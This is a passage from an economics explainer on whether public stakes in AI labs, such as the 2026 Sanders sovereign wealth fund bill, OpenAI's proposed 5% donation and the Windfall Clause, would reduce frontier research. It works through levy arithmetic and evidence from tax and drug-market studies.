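# Would Public Ownership of AI Labs Slow Frontier Research? Evidence from State-Owned and Profit-Capped Firms

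## What would public ownership of an AI lab mean, and what has been proposed?

An AI lab is a company or institute that trains the most capable general AI models. The leading American labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, belong to founders, staff, private investors and larger technology companies. Under public ownership, a government or a fund held for citizens would own all or part of such a lab. The idea became a political issue in the United States in 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced a bill to take half of every large AI company. OpenAI reportedly suggested a public stake of 5%, and President Donald Trump said he might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. The main objection is that owners who must share the gains will invest less in frontier research, work that aims to push AI capability beyond the best existing models.

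Under public ownership, a company's shares belong to the state, or to a fund that holds them for everybody, whether or not they trade on an exchange. This differs from "going public", in which a company lists its shares on an exchange where anyone can buy them. After a listing, the owners are still mostly private people and investment funds.

### Money and votes

An ordinary share gives its owner a claim on the company's value and a say in how it is run. The owner receives part of any dividend, and part of the proceeds if someone buys the whole company, and also gains when the share price rises. Shareholders exercise control mainly by voting for the board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and approves the largest spending decisions.

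The right to control a company and the right to a share of its value are easy to separate. Many technology companies issue several classes of stock with different voting power, so founders can keep control while owning a small part of the value. A government can also hold either right without the other.

| Form | Who gets the money | Who gets the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Passive minority stake | The public, in proportion to its shares; private owners keep the rest | Private owners in practice, because the public holder does not use its votes or board seats to direct the company |
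| Controlling stake | The public and private owners, in proportion to their shares | The public holder, which can choose the board |
| Full nationalisation | The state alone | The state alone |
| Golden share | Private owners, almost entirely | Private owners, except that the government can veto certain named decisions |
| Profit sharing | Private owners, minus a fixed fraction of profits that goes to the public or to charity | Private owners, unless shares change hands as well |
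| Profit cap | Investors up to a ceiling; a charity, the state or some other named recipient beyond it | Whoever held them before; the cap alone moves no votes |

How the state acquires its shares also matters. If a government buys newly issued stock, the company receives cash that it can spend on research. *Democrats debate taking a page from Trump's economic playbook* (Harder, 2026) quotes Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations, who argues that government equity can act as "patient capital" for risky, slow projects that private investors would avoid. If the company donates the stock or hands it over as a tax, it receives no cash, and its existing owners hold a smaller percentage of the same business (dilution). The Sanders bill and the plan reported for OpenAI both work in this second way, so Hillman's argument does not apply to them, even if it holds for mines and chip factories.

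### The Sanders bill

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825; U.S. Senate, 2026) on 18 June 2026. The bill is structured as an excise tax that companies would pay in stock.

The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would require a company to create enough new shares for the Treasury to hold 50% of all outstanding equity immediately after the payment. A company with 100 shares would therefore issue another 100, since 50 new shares would give the Treasury only a third of the enlarged total. In general, a public stake of fraction *s* in a company with *N* existing shares takes *sN*/(1 − *s*) new ones. A 5% stake takes about 5.3 new shares for every 100 existing ones. A 50% stake takes as many new shares as already exist, which halves every current owner's percentage.

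The payment must also match each class of stock. If founders hold special shares with ten votes apiece, the Treasury receives an equal number of those shares, which gives it half the votes as well as half the value. In a simple majority vote, half the votes can block a motion but not pass one. Sanders's June 2026 op-ed, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, described the aim similarly, as equal representation on each board and the power to block harmful decisions and push for helpful ones. The public's holding would be on the border between a minority and a controlling stake. If private shareholders were divided or absent, half the votes would usually prevail.

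A press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, describes a "one-time" tax, but after the first payment the bill charges the same tax on any new shares the company issues, including stock it gives to employees. A lab that sold 20 new shares to investors would have to issue 20 more to the Treasury, so half of the shares in every later funding round would bring in no cash. This rule keeps the public holding at 50%, whereas an ordinary shareholder who invested no more money would own a smaller percentage after each round. The tax also applies to staff awards granted before the law but vesting after it. Share buybacks do not reduce what a company owes.

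The tax applies to companies with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI business. "AI business" is broad here. It takes in the following:

- AI data centres;
- chips and other computing equipment for those data centres, or for training and running AI models at scale;
- the development, distribution or sale of models trained with at least 10^25 computing operations;
- advanced robotics.

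A chipmaker could thus owe the tax without training any models, while a lab that did ambitious research but sold almost nothing would not owe it until its receipts grew.

The Federal Trade Commission, the US competition regulator, would give companies that combine AI with other business 90 days from enactment to split. After the split, the AI company could not run, own or finance any other kind of business, share directors or officers with a non-AI company, or enter joint ventures with one. No company with other lines of business could hold it. Alphabet would have to give up Google DeepMind, much of whose work it funds from advertising revenue. The bill does not define "held", and a strict reading might even stop Microsoft from keeping its shares in OpenAI. This part of the bill could affect research budgets as much as the 50%, because it would cut some labs off from their parent companies'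 profits.

Seven commissioners would run the fund. The president would appoint them, with the Senate's consent, from lists provided by the Senate majority leader (four seats) and the Speaker of the House (three), and no more than four could belong to one party. Each would serve for five years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. One seat would go to a representative of labour, one to someone experienced in managing large public funds, and one to someone experienced in AI. Others would cover privacy and public safety or national security. Commissioners could not own a stake in the companies they oversee, and could not take a job with one for five years after leaving.

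This Independent Commission for Democratic AI would cast the fund's votes and place as many representatives on each board as the shares allow. It would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The list does not include technical progress or return on investment. The representatives could pursue the listed goals even where these conflict with the company's financial interests, and the bill shields them from legal challenge for doing so. However, the commission could not use its votes to coordinate the conduct of competing companies, which would seem to rule out using the fund to make rival labs slow down together, at least where this affected how they compete.

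Each year Congress could draw on the fund for up to 5% of its average market value, minus running costs, for direct payments and services such as health care and housing. Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations and that the first payment would exceed $1,000 per person. That payment is consistent with dividing 5% of the fund, or $350 billion, among roughly 340 million Americans.

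Cash for the payouts would be hard to find, because no payout may require the fund to sell shares. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from dividends but acknowledged that many AI firms are not yet profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*. A full 5% payout at today's valuations would take $350 billion. Because the fund would own half the stock and dividends go equally to all holders of a class of stock, the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion in total. Projections cited in the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) put AI-related investment in the United States at close to $600 billion in 2026. Dividends of $700 billion would compete directly with research and data centres for money, though Congress could appropriate less and the bill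 sets no minimum dividend.

### Where the design comes from

Sanders wrote that the idea "has been proposed by scholars", without naming them. The closest match is *Sharing the Algorithm*, an article in the *Columbia Journal of Tax Law* by two American law professors, Bearer-Friend and Polcz. They propose a tax that AI firms would pay in equity. Their first option for payment is stock "in exact proportion" to the classes already outstanding, and the same words appear in the bill. They also suggest making large buyers of AI report their purchases to the tax authority, and the bill contains such a rule.

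They prefer shares to cash for three reasons. Young technology firms often report losses for years, so an income tax collects little from them early on, whereas a stake gains value as soon as the company does. A shareholder can also see inside a firm and act before harm occurs, while a regulator tends to react afterwards. Finally, a firm can pay in new shares without having cash on hand.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz favor a much smaller public stake than the bill does, and do not envisage a controlling interest. They insist on a single payment because even a low rate, charged every year, would add up to control. They leave the rate to politics, but say the best one would give the public an adequate voice and enough profit to compensate displaced workers and unpaid creators, while crowding out as little private investment as possible.

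They also expect their tax to delay AI, because investors will put in less money when new shares dilute their holdings, and because public representatives may pause or delay some kinds of development. They judge both drawbacks smaller than the harms AI is already doing. Elsewhere in the article, they call any forecast about investment speculative and suggest that enthusiasm for AI stocks is probably strong enough to withstand the tax. The two passages are consistent if the delay is small, but the article doesn't estimate it.

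The legal basis is also uncertain. The Constitution lets Congress tax, but requires the government to compensate owners when it takes their property. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect owners to sue on that ground, but argue that issuing new shares does not confiscate existing ones. The Congressional Research Service also warns of a constitutional challenge.

### What OpenAI and the White House have floated

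OpenAI suggested a looser arrangement in its 2026 policy paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. A "public wealth fund" would give every citizen, including those who own no investments, a stake in AI-driven growth. Anthropic has proposed "national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in A.I.", as quoted by Sanders, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written more about taxing companies and capital gains to pay for income support.

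A more concrete plan surfaced in June, when CNBC, as relayed by SiliconANGLE (2026), reported that White House officials had been talking with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for over a year about OpenAI donating equity to the government. The shares would go into an investment vehicle through which Americans could share in AI profits. Press reports put OpenAI's offer at 5%. A stake of that size would not change who controls the company, and Sanders has objected on this point. Roll Call reports that he wants to go further than Altman and give the public the ability to refuse harmful developments.

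The sums would still be large. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) values 2% of a $3 trillion company at $60 billion; a 5% stake would be worth $150 billion. Axios adds that a government with such a holding has a financial reason to help the company grow. If so, a small passive stake might bring friendlier policy and faster research, the opposite of what the objection predicts.

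Trump's statements have stayed general. In June he spoke of giving "pieces" of the AI companies to the public, which would become a partner in them. eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* cites a Semafor report that officials had considered putting AI shares into either "Trump Accounts", government-seeded investment accounts for children, or a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned fund that holds shares and other assets for the public. The Congressional Research Service noted that the administration had released no details as of July. In *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, Stan (2026) reported on 1 October that when *TIME* asked Trump about stakes in the two companies, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that".

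The fund does not exist yet. Trump called for one in an executive order of February 2025, but Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* quotes Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointing out that an executive order cannot create it. The White House approach differs most clearly from the Senate bill on consent. The administration has so far taken its stakes in companies, including Intel, with their formal agreement, according to Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*, though some may have agreed under pressure.

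### The Windfall Clause

An older proposal would transfer no shares. *The Windfall Clause*, published in 2020 by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues working with the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, proposed that AI firms bind themselves in advance to donate a large part of any extreme profits to benefit humanity broadly. Profits count as extreme if no firm could reach them without a transformative breakthrough in AI, and they are measured against world economic output. A signatory would owe nothing at ordinary levels of profit, and would owe a larger fraction of its profits as they grew relative to world output.

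This is the mildest form of profit sharing. It is voluntary and needs no legislation, private owners keep every vote, and the firm owes money only if its investors do so well that they would be very rich even after paying. Its weakness is that a firm that expects such profits has the most reason not to sign. The Congressional Research Service left it out of its August survey of ways to share AI equity, and the 2026 debate has focused on shares instead.

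### After the midterm elections

The Sanders bill was still in committee in August, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, and Roll Call had judged it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and Sanders would have to introduce it again. A new version would need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto.

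The elections of November 2026 strengthened the Democrats, some of whom have become more open to government stakes in companies generally. Harder reported on 12 November that the administration had announced more than $30 billion of investments across nearly 50 deals in semiconductors, critical minerals and energy, and that Democrats were debating whether to copy the approach. Jennifer Granholm, energy secretary under President Biden, told Harder that the government might take "a little bit of an ownership slice" for reasons of security or competitiveness, but ruled out state ownership of enterprises. The small stake she described is much closer to OpenAI's 5% than to Sanders's half. Representative Sean Casten of Illinois called buying stakes in listed companies dangerous. The Democrats were debating stakes in clean energy and infrastructure, not AI labs.

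### Slower than what, and by what route?

Whether public ownership would slow frontier research depends on the comparison, and the natural one is with the same lab, at the same moment in the technology's development, under the private owners it would otherwise have. If Congress would otherwise have raised the money through, say, a higher corporate income tax, the fair comparison is with a private lab that pays that tax. Spending and progress also need separate measures, because a lab can spend less and waste less, or spend as much as before on different work. A slowdown at one lab may not slow the whole field, since rivals and other countries may carry on.

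Public ownership could slow a lab's research in three ways. The lab might have less money, because new investors pay less for diluted shares or because dividends reduce its cash. Its founders, managers and researchers might have weaker incentives, because they earn less from each success. Or it might make different decisions, because someone on the board wants something other than the fastest progress. A small passive stake would give the public little influence over those decisions, and a windfall pledge would give it almost none. The Sanders bill could have all three effects, and Sanders considers the third a benefit. When he introduced the bill, he said the American people "must have the ability to slow it down".

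## Why might taking a share of the gains reduce research?

Frontier research is expensive and may produce nothing. Private investors fund it because they expect to keep the gains when it succeeds, and a levy that gives part of those gains to the public lowers their expected return. Some projects that looked only slightly better than the alternatives will then fall below the required return, the lowest expected return at which investors will fund a project. Investors put their money elsewhere, and nobody does the research.

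The economic argument goes back to Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), which treats invention as the production of information. Nobody can predict the result from the money spent, and insurance against failure hardly exists because an insured inventor would have less reason to succeed. Information is also easy to copy. Any buyer can reproduce it at little cost, a product built on it reveals some of it, and employees carry it to their next employer. A firm that pays for research therefore collects only part of the benefit, so Arrow expected a market economy to do too little research, especially basic research. His model also suggested a bias against major inventions, because an inventor could collect the whole benefit of a modest cost saving, but a radical one would lower prices and leave customers with some of the gain.

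If Arrow is right, a levy reduces a reward that was already too small. His own remedy, however, was for government, or another body "not governed by profit-and-loss criteria", to finance research. The reward is too small compared with the total benefit to society, in a model where no research harms bystanders. Someone who thinks frontier AI research is dangerous could therefore accept all of Arrow's reasoning and still not want more of that research.

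### Who makes the argument about AI

Adam Thierer warned in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that government ownership "will undermine competition and innovation". According to American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition*, government equity stakes "would likely poison the well of innovation". The two organisations are free-market think tanks, and they are mainly worried about government control. They expect officials to pick the winning firms and technologies, and companies to compete for political favour instead of customers. That could slow research even if investors kept all the profit.

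An essay from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, addresses the argument about returns more directly. It says that the value of AI, unlike that of the oil behind Norway's sovereign wealth fund, depends on private firms continuing to innovate, so "policies affecting ownership also influence incentives". The essay says the effects may be modest in some industries but could be much larger for AI because so many other industries use it. Neither Hoover nor the American Action Forum estimates how much investment would fall.

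The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would collect its tax in new shares, so paying it would not itself reduce a lab's cash. Gross receipts only determine which companies owe the tax. R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* misreads the bill as taxing gross receipts, which would take away money that labs now reinvest.

### One project, four sets of terms

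Suppose a lab worth $100 billion is considering a research project that costs $10 billion. Investors expect it to return $16 billion in present value, which is future money discounted to today at the return they require. The project is therefore worth funding if they receive anything above $10 billion in present value. The table shows what existing and new private investors together would pay and receive under four arrangements. In the last three, the public already owns half the lab.

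| Terms | Private investors pay | Private investors receive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No levy | $10 billion | $16 billion | Goes ahead |
| 50% levy on shares already issued, none on new shares | $10 billion | $13–16 billion, depending on the price of the new shares | Goes ahead |
| 50% levy on shares already issued and on new ones | $10 billion | $8 billion | Stops |
| The state pays half the cost and takes half the return | $5 billion | $8 billion | Goes ahead |

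A levy on existing shares alone takes money from the people who hold them, but it does not make the next project a bad investment. Suppose that after the levy, the old private owners and the public each hold $50 billion of a lab's shares. The lab then sells new shares to raise $10 billion for a project that would bring its total value to $116 billion. The new investors need shares worth at least $10 billion. If they get exactly that, $106 billion is left for the private owners and the public, or $53 billion each. Both gain $3 billion, so the lab still has reason to proceed.

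The result changes if the levy also applies to new shares. The lab must then give the Treasury a free share for each one it sells. The new investors still need shares worth $10 billion, so the Treasury also gets $10 billion worth, leaving only $96 billion for the existing holders. The old private owners' half falls from $50 billion to $48 billion, so they would vote against the project. A different share price would only move the loss between old and new private investors.

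If a levy takes a fraction *s* of all new shares, a project funded with new shares has to return at least its cost divided by (1 − *s*). A $10 billion project would have to return $20 billion under a 50% levy and about $10.5 billion under a 5% levy. A 5% levy on new shares would therefore stop only projects that were barely worth doing, whereas a 50% levy would stop some very good ones.

The Sanders bill in the U.S. Senate uses the harsher terms, because its tax also applies to later share issues. The shares that go to the Treasury do not count as new issues, so they do not trigger more tax. The bill has no waiver for a project that would benefit both the public and private owners. In the example, the public would gain $8 billion if the project went ahead and nothing if private owners refused to fund it.

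### Where the money comes from

Labs can also pay for research from past profits. Suppose the same lab has $10 billion in retained earnings. If it spends the money on the project, the private owners and the public each give up $5 billion in dividends and then receive $8 billion. The public has paid half the cost, so the project goes ahead. A levy on new shares therefore distorts spending from retained earnings much less than spending from new outside equity.

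This would have been reassuring in Arrow's day, when he observed that industry relied far more on internal money than on outside shareholders. The independent AI labs, however, depend on new investors. R Street, citing leaked accounts, reports that OpenAI's operating loss in 2025 was 160%, presumably of revenue, and that Anthropic was struggling to reach profitability. A lab that loses money has no past profits to spend, so the levy would burden these labs most. Google DeepMind would be much better placed if the bill did not also separate it from Alphabet.

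A lab could also avoid the levy by borrowing, because the bill defines equity as stock or partnership interests and does not mention debt. If a lender provides the $10 billion and gets back $10 billion in present value, the remaining $6 billion goes to the shareholders, half of it to the private ones. A lab could therefore borrow to fund the project even if it would not fund it by issuing shares. Loans that later convert into stock would probably trigger the levy when they converted. But lenders want fixed repayments and something to seize if the borrower defaults, so a data centre suits them better than a research programme that may find nothing.

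R Street predicts that lenders would expect the government to rescue a company it partly owned, and so would stop watching how much risk the company took. The bill forbids using the fund for rescues, but R Street points out that similar disclaimers did not stop the government from helping government-sponsored enterprises. If lenders did expect a rescue, labs could borrow more cheaply and might take on more risky research. The essay contains reasons to expect both less investment and more risk-taking. Which effect is larger would depend on how far labs could borrow instead of selling shares.

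Staff pay raises a similar problem. A lab that gives a researcher $1 million in stock would have to issue another $1 million to the Treasury. This makes stock twice as costly to existing shareholders as the same amount in cash, but an unprofitable lab lacks cash. Arrow noted that managers who own only part of a company already receive less than the full reward for good decisions. He thought that bonuses, profit sharing or prestige could partly make up for this, and at least prestige would be unaffected by the levy.

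The levy would deter investment in start-ups years before they owed any tax. Suppose investors are considering putting $100 million into a new lab, with a one in ten chance that their holding will be worth $1.6 billion and a nine in ten chance that it will be worth nothing. Without the levy, their expected return is $160 million, so they invest. With it, the Treasury takes half if the lab succeeds, because its receipts will then pass $200 million a year. The expected return falls to $80 million, less than the investors would put in, so they don't invest. The public would share in the gains from successful start-ups but not in the losses from failed ones, which never reach the threshold. Investors could avoid the levy by selling the start-up to an established lab for cash before it reached the threshold. The levy would then encourage promising firms to sell themselves to existing labs instead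 of growing into rivals.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz's milder tax has this problem too. Companies that qualify as AI firms in later years would also owe it, so even though each company pays only once, it is a permanent tax on entering the industry.

### When the state shares the losses

The last row of the table illustrates the effect of a cash-flow tax, a kind of tax that the American economist E. Cary Brown described in 1948. The state pays a fraction *s* of every cost and takes the same fraction of every return, which leaves private investors with (1 − *s*) times the project's surplus. Their share is positive whenever the surplus is positive, so the tax never turns a good project into a bad one.

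*Proportional Income Taxation and Risk-Taking* (Domar and Musgrave, 1944) had already gone further by considering risk. It distinguishes taxes that leave losses with the investor from taxes with "full loss offset", under which the government bears the same share of a loss as it takes of a gain. Full loss offset can increase risk-taking. Suppose the $10 billion project has an even chance of returning $32 billion or nothing. If the state bears half the cost and takes half the return, the investor risks $5 billion for a possible return of $16 billion. An investor who was comfortable with the original gamble can now back two such projects, which doubles the research. If the projects succeed or fail together, the investor again risks $10 billion for a possible return of $32 billion.

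Hlouskova and Tsigaris (2021), in *Capital Income Taxation Under Full Loss Offset Provisions*, rank this among the most robust findings in theoretical public finance, and note how far it departs from the popular view that taxes hurt investment. The finding assumes that the investor's appetite for risk does not change with wealth, that there is a second project as good as the first, and that the government actually pays its share of the losses. Weisbach (2002), in *Taxation and Risk Taking with Multiple Tax Rates*, extended the analysis to systems that tax some assets more heavily than others, as a levy on AI alone would. He found that such a tax generally works partly like a fixed subsidy for buying the lower-taxed assets. A tax that singled out AI could therefore push some money towards other industries, even with perfect loss sharing.

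Cost sharing also gives owners less reason to prevent waste. If the government bears half the costs, a lab that wastes $10 million loses only $5 million of its private owners' money. In a comment printed with Arrow's paper, Charles Hitch of the RAND Corporation described what happened when the US military paid the full cost of developing aircraft. Before the Second World War, companies had built prototypes with their own money, and the losers of a competition lost what they had spent. Later they competed with drawings, and the winner developed the aircraft at government expense. Companies submitted optimistic estimates, the Air Force tended to favour the most optimistic ones, and unrealistic contracts caused long delays. Private owners who pay half the costs have more reason to be careful than those companies did, but less than owners who pay everything.

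The corporate tax already makes the government a partner of sorts. Avi-Yonah, in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms*, recalls an argument by the economist Dean Baker, who would replace the tax with government-owned stock. The government takes 21% of a company's profits and lets it deduct losses from later profits. This shares losses imperfectly, since a company that never makes a profit never gets the deduction.

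If a lab fails, the public's half of the shares becomes worthless along with everyone else's. But the public paid nothing for that half, and it contributes nothing when the lab raises new money. The Sanders bill doesn't provide for the fund to buy newly issued shares. If the fund paid for half of each new issue, it would keep its 50% stake, and good projects would still be worth funding. That would take a lot of cash, though, and the levy supplies only stock.

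### Will there be another levy?

So far the example has assumed that investors believe the government. A government that wants both research and revenue has good reason to promise that it will impose a levy only once. After the labs have spent the money and the research has succeeded, it has good reason to take more, because the labs cannot undo the work. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the policy that was best to announce is no longer the best to carry out. Investors who expect this invest less from the start, even if the second levy never comes.

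How much this fear could matter depends on what a project would return. Suppose a separate company owes nothing on its new shares and needs $10 billion for a project, and investors think there is a probability *p* that the government will take half their holding before the project pays off. If the project would return $16 billion, they expect to receive $16 × (1 − *p*/2) billion, so they will still fund it unless they think another levy is more than 75% likely. If it would return $12 billion, they won't fund it if they think the chance is more than one in three.

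Investors might reasonably worry that a first levy of stock would make a second one easier. *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, which Bearer-Friend and Polcz published after Sanders introduced his bill, describes taxes paid in stock as a tool with uses far beyond AI. Their example is taking 2% of the stock of every company listed on a US exchange to pay for a trillion-dollar reparations fund. In an earlier article they had insisted on a single payment, and they may well mean one payment per purpose. Avi-Yonah raises the possibility of collecting shares every year and objects that this could completely dilute the private owners. At 5% a year, they would hold less than half the company after 14 years.

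Hoover draws a parallel with the Social Security Act of 1935, which was supposed to build up a large reserve from payroll taxes. Congress mostly abandoned that plan within four years. Hoover worries that politicians would spend a fund's assets early, not that they would tax the companies again. But a government that had spent its first stake would have more reason to want another.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that a tax set out in law is more predictable than private deals with the White House. They argue that such deals leave companies exposed to more surprises like the orders from the executive branch that forced Anthropic to take its Fable model offline at short notice. This is a fair point, since investors in AI labs already face political risk, and a law with fixed rules might reduce it. But the law could not prevent another levy, because one Congress cannot stop the next from passing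 a new tax.

A voluntary stake might make investment more attractive. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) suggest that AI companies are willing to give up stock because they expect favourable government policy worth more than the stock in return. If they are right, a lab that donated 5% could find it easier to raise money afterwards. That would worry anyone hoping to restrain the lab, but it would not slow its research.

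### The same dispute over the Windfall Clause

The Windfall Clause, a voluntary pledge to donate part of any extreme profits, met the same objection. One critic gave the example of a moderately risky project that is attractive because it returns 20% before tax. If corporate tax takes about 25% of that return and the clause takes about 50%, the investor is left with a 5% return, almost certainly less than the company's cost of capital.

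The critic's figure comes from adding the two rates, which leaves the investor a quarter of the original 20%, or 5%. This is correct if the company donates half its pre-tax profits and gets no tax relief on the gift, as the critic assumed. If the gift is fully deductible, or the company calculates it from profits after tax, the rates compound and the investor keeps 20% × 0.75 × 0.5 = 7.5%. US law generally lets a company deduct gifts only up to 10% of its taxable income, so an American company would end up closer to 5%. Many companies would turn down a risky project at either figure.

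However, the calculation leaves out the effect on costs. A donation based on profits shrinks when profits shrink, and companies normally subtract research spending from profits. Suppose a firm is profitable enough to owe half of each extra dollar of profit. If it spends $10 billion more on research, it donates $5 billion less. If the research then brings in $16 billion, it donates $8 billion more. The public in effect pays half the cost and takes half the return, so the project is still worth doing. The objection is stronger for buildings and equipment, because companies deduct their cost over many years.

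This disincentive also applies to a lab that does its research now, while it owes nothing, and earns extreme profits later. Its investors pay the whole cost of the research but give up a large part of the gain. OpenAI and Anthropic are in this position. Any one company is unlikely to earn extreme profits, so promising to share them costs little on average, but some investors may be buying shares in these labs mainly for that small chance.

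Applying the clause only to shares that existed when the company signed would protect new investors. If a company signed with 80 shares and then issued 10 more, the highest rate would fall from 50% of profits to 44.4%. The critic considered this version but found it too easy to escape, because three founders could sign before raising money and then reduce the public's claim to about 1% over several funding rounds. The Sanders bill prevents this by matching every new share, but matching also taxes the money that pays for new research. The designers of a public stake have to let it shrink, pay to maintain it, or make new investors pay.

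One Windfall Clause author accepted that it would discourage innovation to some extent, but thought its benefits probably outweighed this. The author also suggested that executives and engineers might care a great deal about being first to build highly capable AI, whatever they were paid. It is less obvious that the pension funds and other investors who pay for the computers share this motive.

### How strong are the replies?

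Bearer-Friend and Polcz admit that any forecast about investment is speculative. They rely partly on strong demand for AI stocks, but also note that some scholars think the tax system already subsidises AI heavily, so a new tax would only move it back towards equal treatment. That argument bears on whether the tax is fair or efficient, but it does not show that research would hold up, because removing a subsidy also reduces investment. In a footnote, they concede that a lab may find it harder to raise capital after paying the tax.

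Their better defence is that their own tax would exempt shares a company sold after paying it. An established lab could then still fund any project that was worth funding before, provided investors believed there would be no second levy. The damage would fall mostly on start-ups that had not yet paid. This defence does not apply to the Sanders bill, because it taxes new shares.

The argument therefore depends mainly on the claim that a levy cuts the return on new investment. This is true of the Sanders bill whenever a lab sells shares to pay for research. It is mostly false of a single 5% donation, and of spending from past profits under almost any of the proposals. Opponents are therefore wrong to treat all public stakes alike, and supporters are wrong to answer that the tax only affects people who are already rich. A billionaire's existing shares can be taxed heavily without reducing research,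 but investors asked for the next $10 billion can still refuse to provide it.

Where the levy does apply to new money, the amount of research lost depends on how many projects are close to the required return. Under the Sanders bill, a lab would drop every share-funded project expected to return less than twice its cost. High share prices, which Bearer-Friend and Polcz rely on, don't show how many projects that would be. A company's share price reflects the value of everything it does, including its best products, while the projects at risk are the ones it was least sure about.

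## How has research responded where profits were taxed or limited?

Past changes in taxes and markets give some idea of how much research a levy would stop. Economists study how the number of patents or new products changed when the reward for them did, and usually report an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by 1%. If inventors produce 0.5% fewer patents when they keep 1% less of the proceeds, the elasticity is 0.5. Large changes compound, so if investors keep a fraction *k* of what they kept before, and the elasticity is *e*, output falls to *k*^*e* of its old level. At an elasticity of 0.5, halving the reward would cut output by 29%.

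The best estimates come from studies of American taxes and the drug industry. There is also a useful case study in the American telephone monopoly, which ran one of the most productive laboratories in history while regulators limited its profits.

### A century of American taxes

*Taxation and Innovation in the Twentieth Century* (Akcigit, Grigsby and colleagues, 2021) tracks everyone who had patented in the United States since 1920. It records where each inventor lived, which firm (if any) owned the patents and how often later patents cited them, and matches these records to state and federal tax rates.

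A state may raise taxes when its economy is already in trouble, so a simple comparison of high-tax and low-tax states could mislead. Akcigit and colleagues used several methods to avoid this problem. Where they could, they compared inventors in different tax brackets in the same state and year. They also isolated the part of each tax change that came from federal policy, which no single state's economy is likely to have caused, and compared outcomes before and after sharp tax changes. The methods gave consistent results.

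The study measured the reward for inventing as the net-of-tax rate, the fraction of income left after tax. When a state's corporate net-of-tax rate fell by 1%, the number of patents there fell by between 1.3% and 2.8%. For personal income tax, the fall was between 0.8% and 1.8%. The average number of citations per patent hardly changed, so the inventions lost to higher taxes were not just trivial ones.

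These statewide figures exaggerate the loss to the country because many inventors moved to another state, so Akcigit and colleagues also estimated how individual inventors' output responded to tax. Among inventors who worked for companies, the elasticity to the corporate net-of-tax rate was 0.49 for patents and 0.46 for citations. Self-employed inventors did not change their output in response to corporate tax. The elasticity for moving between states averaged about 1, so most of the statewide response to corporate tax was relocation. For a national levy, 0.49 is the more useful number, although some inventors might leave the country.

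Corporate tax reduced inventors' output, which is a little surprising because a tax that lets firms deduct all research costs immediately should in theory not affect their research decisions. Akcigit and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Some of the inputs to an invention are never recorded as deductible costs, and a firm that cannot easily borrow may fund its next project from the after-tax profits of the last one. This matters less for the independent AI labs, since a lab owes no corporate tax if it makes no profit.

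The result also bears on the hope that AI researchers care more about being first than about money. Akcigit and colleagues mention the popular view that great inventors, such as William Shockley of Bell Labs, ignore financial incentives. Some may well do so, but a company decides how many people and machines its inventors have, and the 0.49 reflects the company's response as well as the inventor's.

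State taxes rarely changed by more than a few percentage points, so the estimate may not hold for a 50% levy. Patents are also a rough measure of AI progress, since labs keep much of their best work secret.

### The 2% that innovators keep

In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus compared productivity growth in American business since 1948 with the extra profits that companies earned from it. He concluded that innovators kept only about 2.2% of the total benefit, while customers received nearly all the rest, mostly through lower prices. This much-quoted estimate seems to suggest that innovators are badly underpaid. *How Schumpeterian Profits Create a Virtuous Cycle of Innovation*, from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, uses it to defend high profits as necessary for risky research.

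If Nordhaus is right, stopping an invention costs the public far more than it costs the inventor. Suppose an invention is worth $100 billion to society and its inventors keep $2.2 billion. A 50% levy on their share would bring the public $1.1 billion if the invention still appeared. If the levy stopped it, the public would lose $97.8 billion. A chance of about 1.1% of stopping the invention would therefore cancel the levy's expected gain.

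This arithmetic probably overstates the loss. Someone else would often make the same invention a few years later, so the usual loss is a delay. The arithmetic also counts all of the benefit as real, which people who fear frontier AI research would dispute.

More importantly, the 2.2% is an average, so it doesn't show how inventors would respond to keeping less. If they would have done the same work for half the money, society would lose nothing from a levy. If 2.2% was the least they would accept, society would lose nearly everything it gained from their work. ITIF's defence of high profits depends on the second case being closer to the truth, which Nordhaus's figure can't establish. Supporters of a levy could also misuse the figure by arguing that half of 2% is too small to matter, when that amount, though perhaps small for society, is half of what investors receive.

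### New drugs and the size of their markets

Like AI labs, drug companies pay for expensive research years before they know whether it will work, and a few successes have to cover the cost of many failures. According to ITIF, only 13.8% of drugs that enter clinical trials are approved in the United States.

It is hard to measure how strongly drug research responds to expected sales because good drugs create their own markets. Acemoglu and Linn solved this problem in *Market Size in Innovation* (2004) by using the baby boom. They worked out how much people of each age spent on each category of drug, held those habits fixed, and calculated how the market for each category would have changed between 1970 and 2000 as the population aged and incomes shifted. These population and income changes, which drug companies did not cause, shrank the potential market for drugs that young people take and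 expanded the market for drugs that middle-aged people take.

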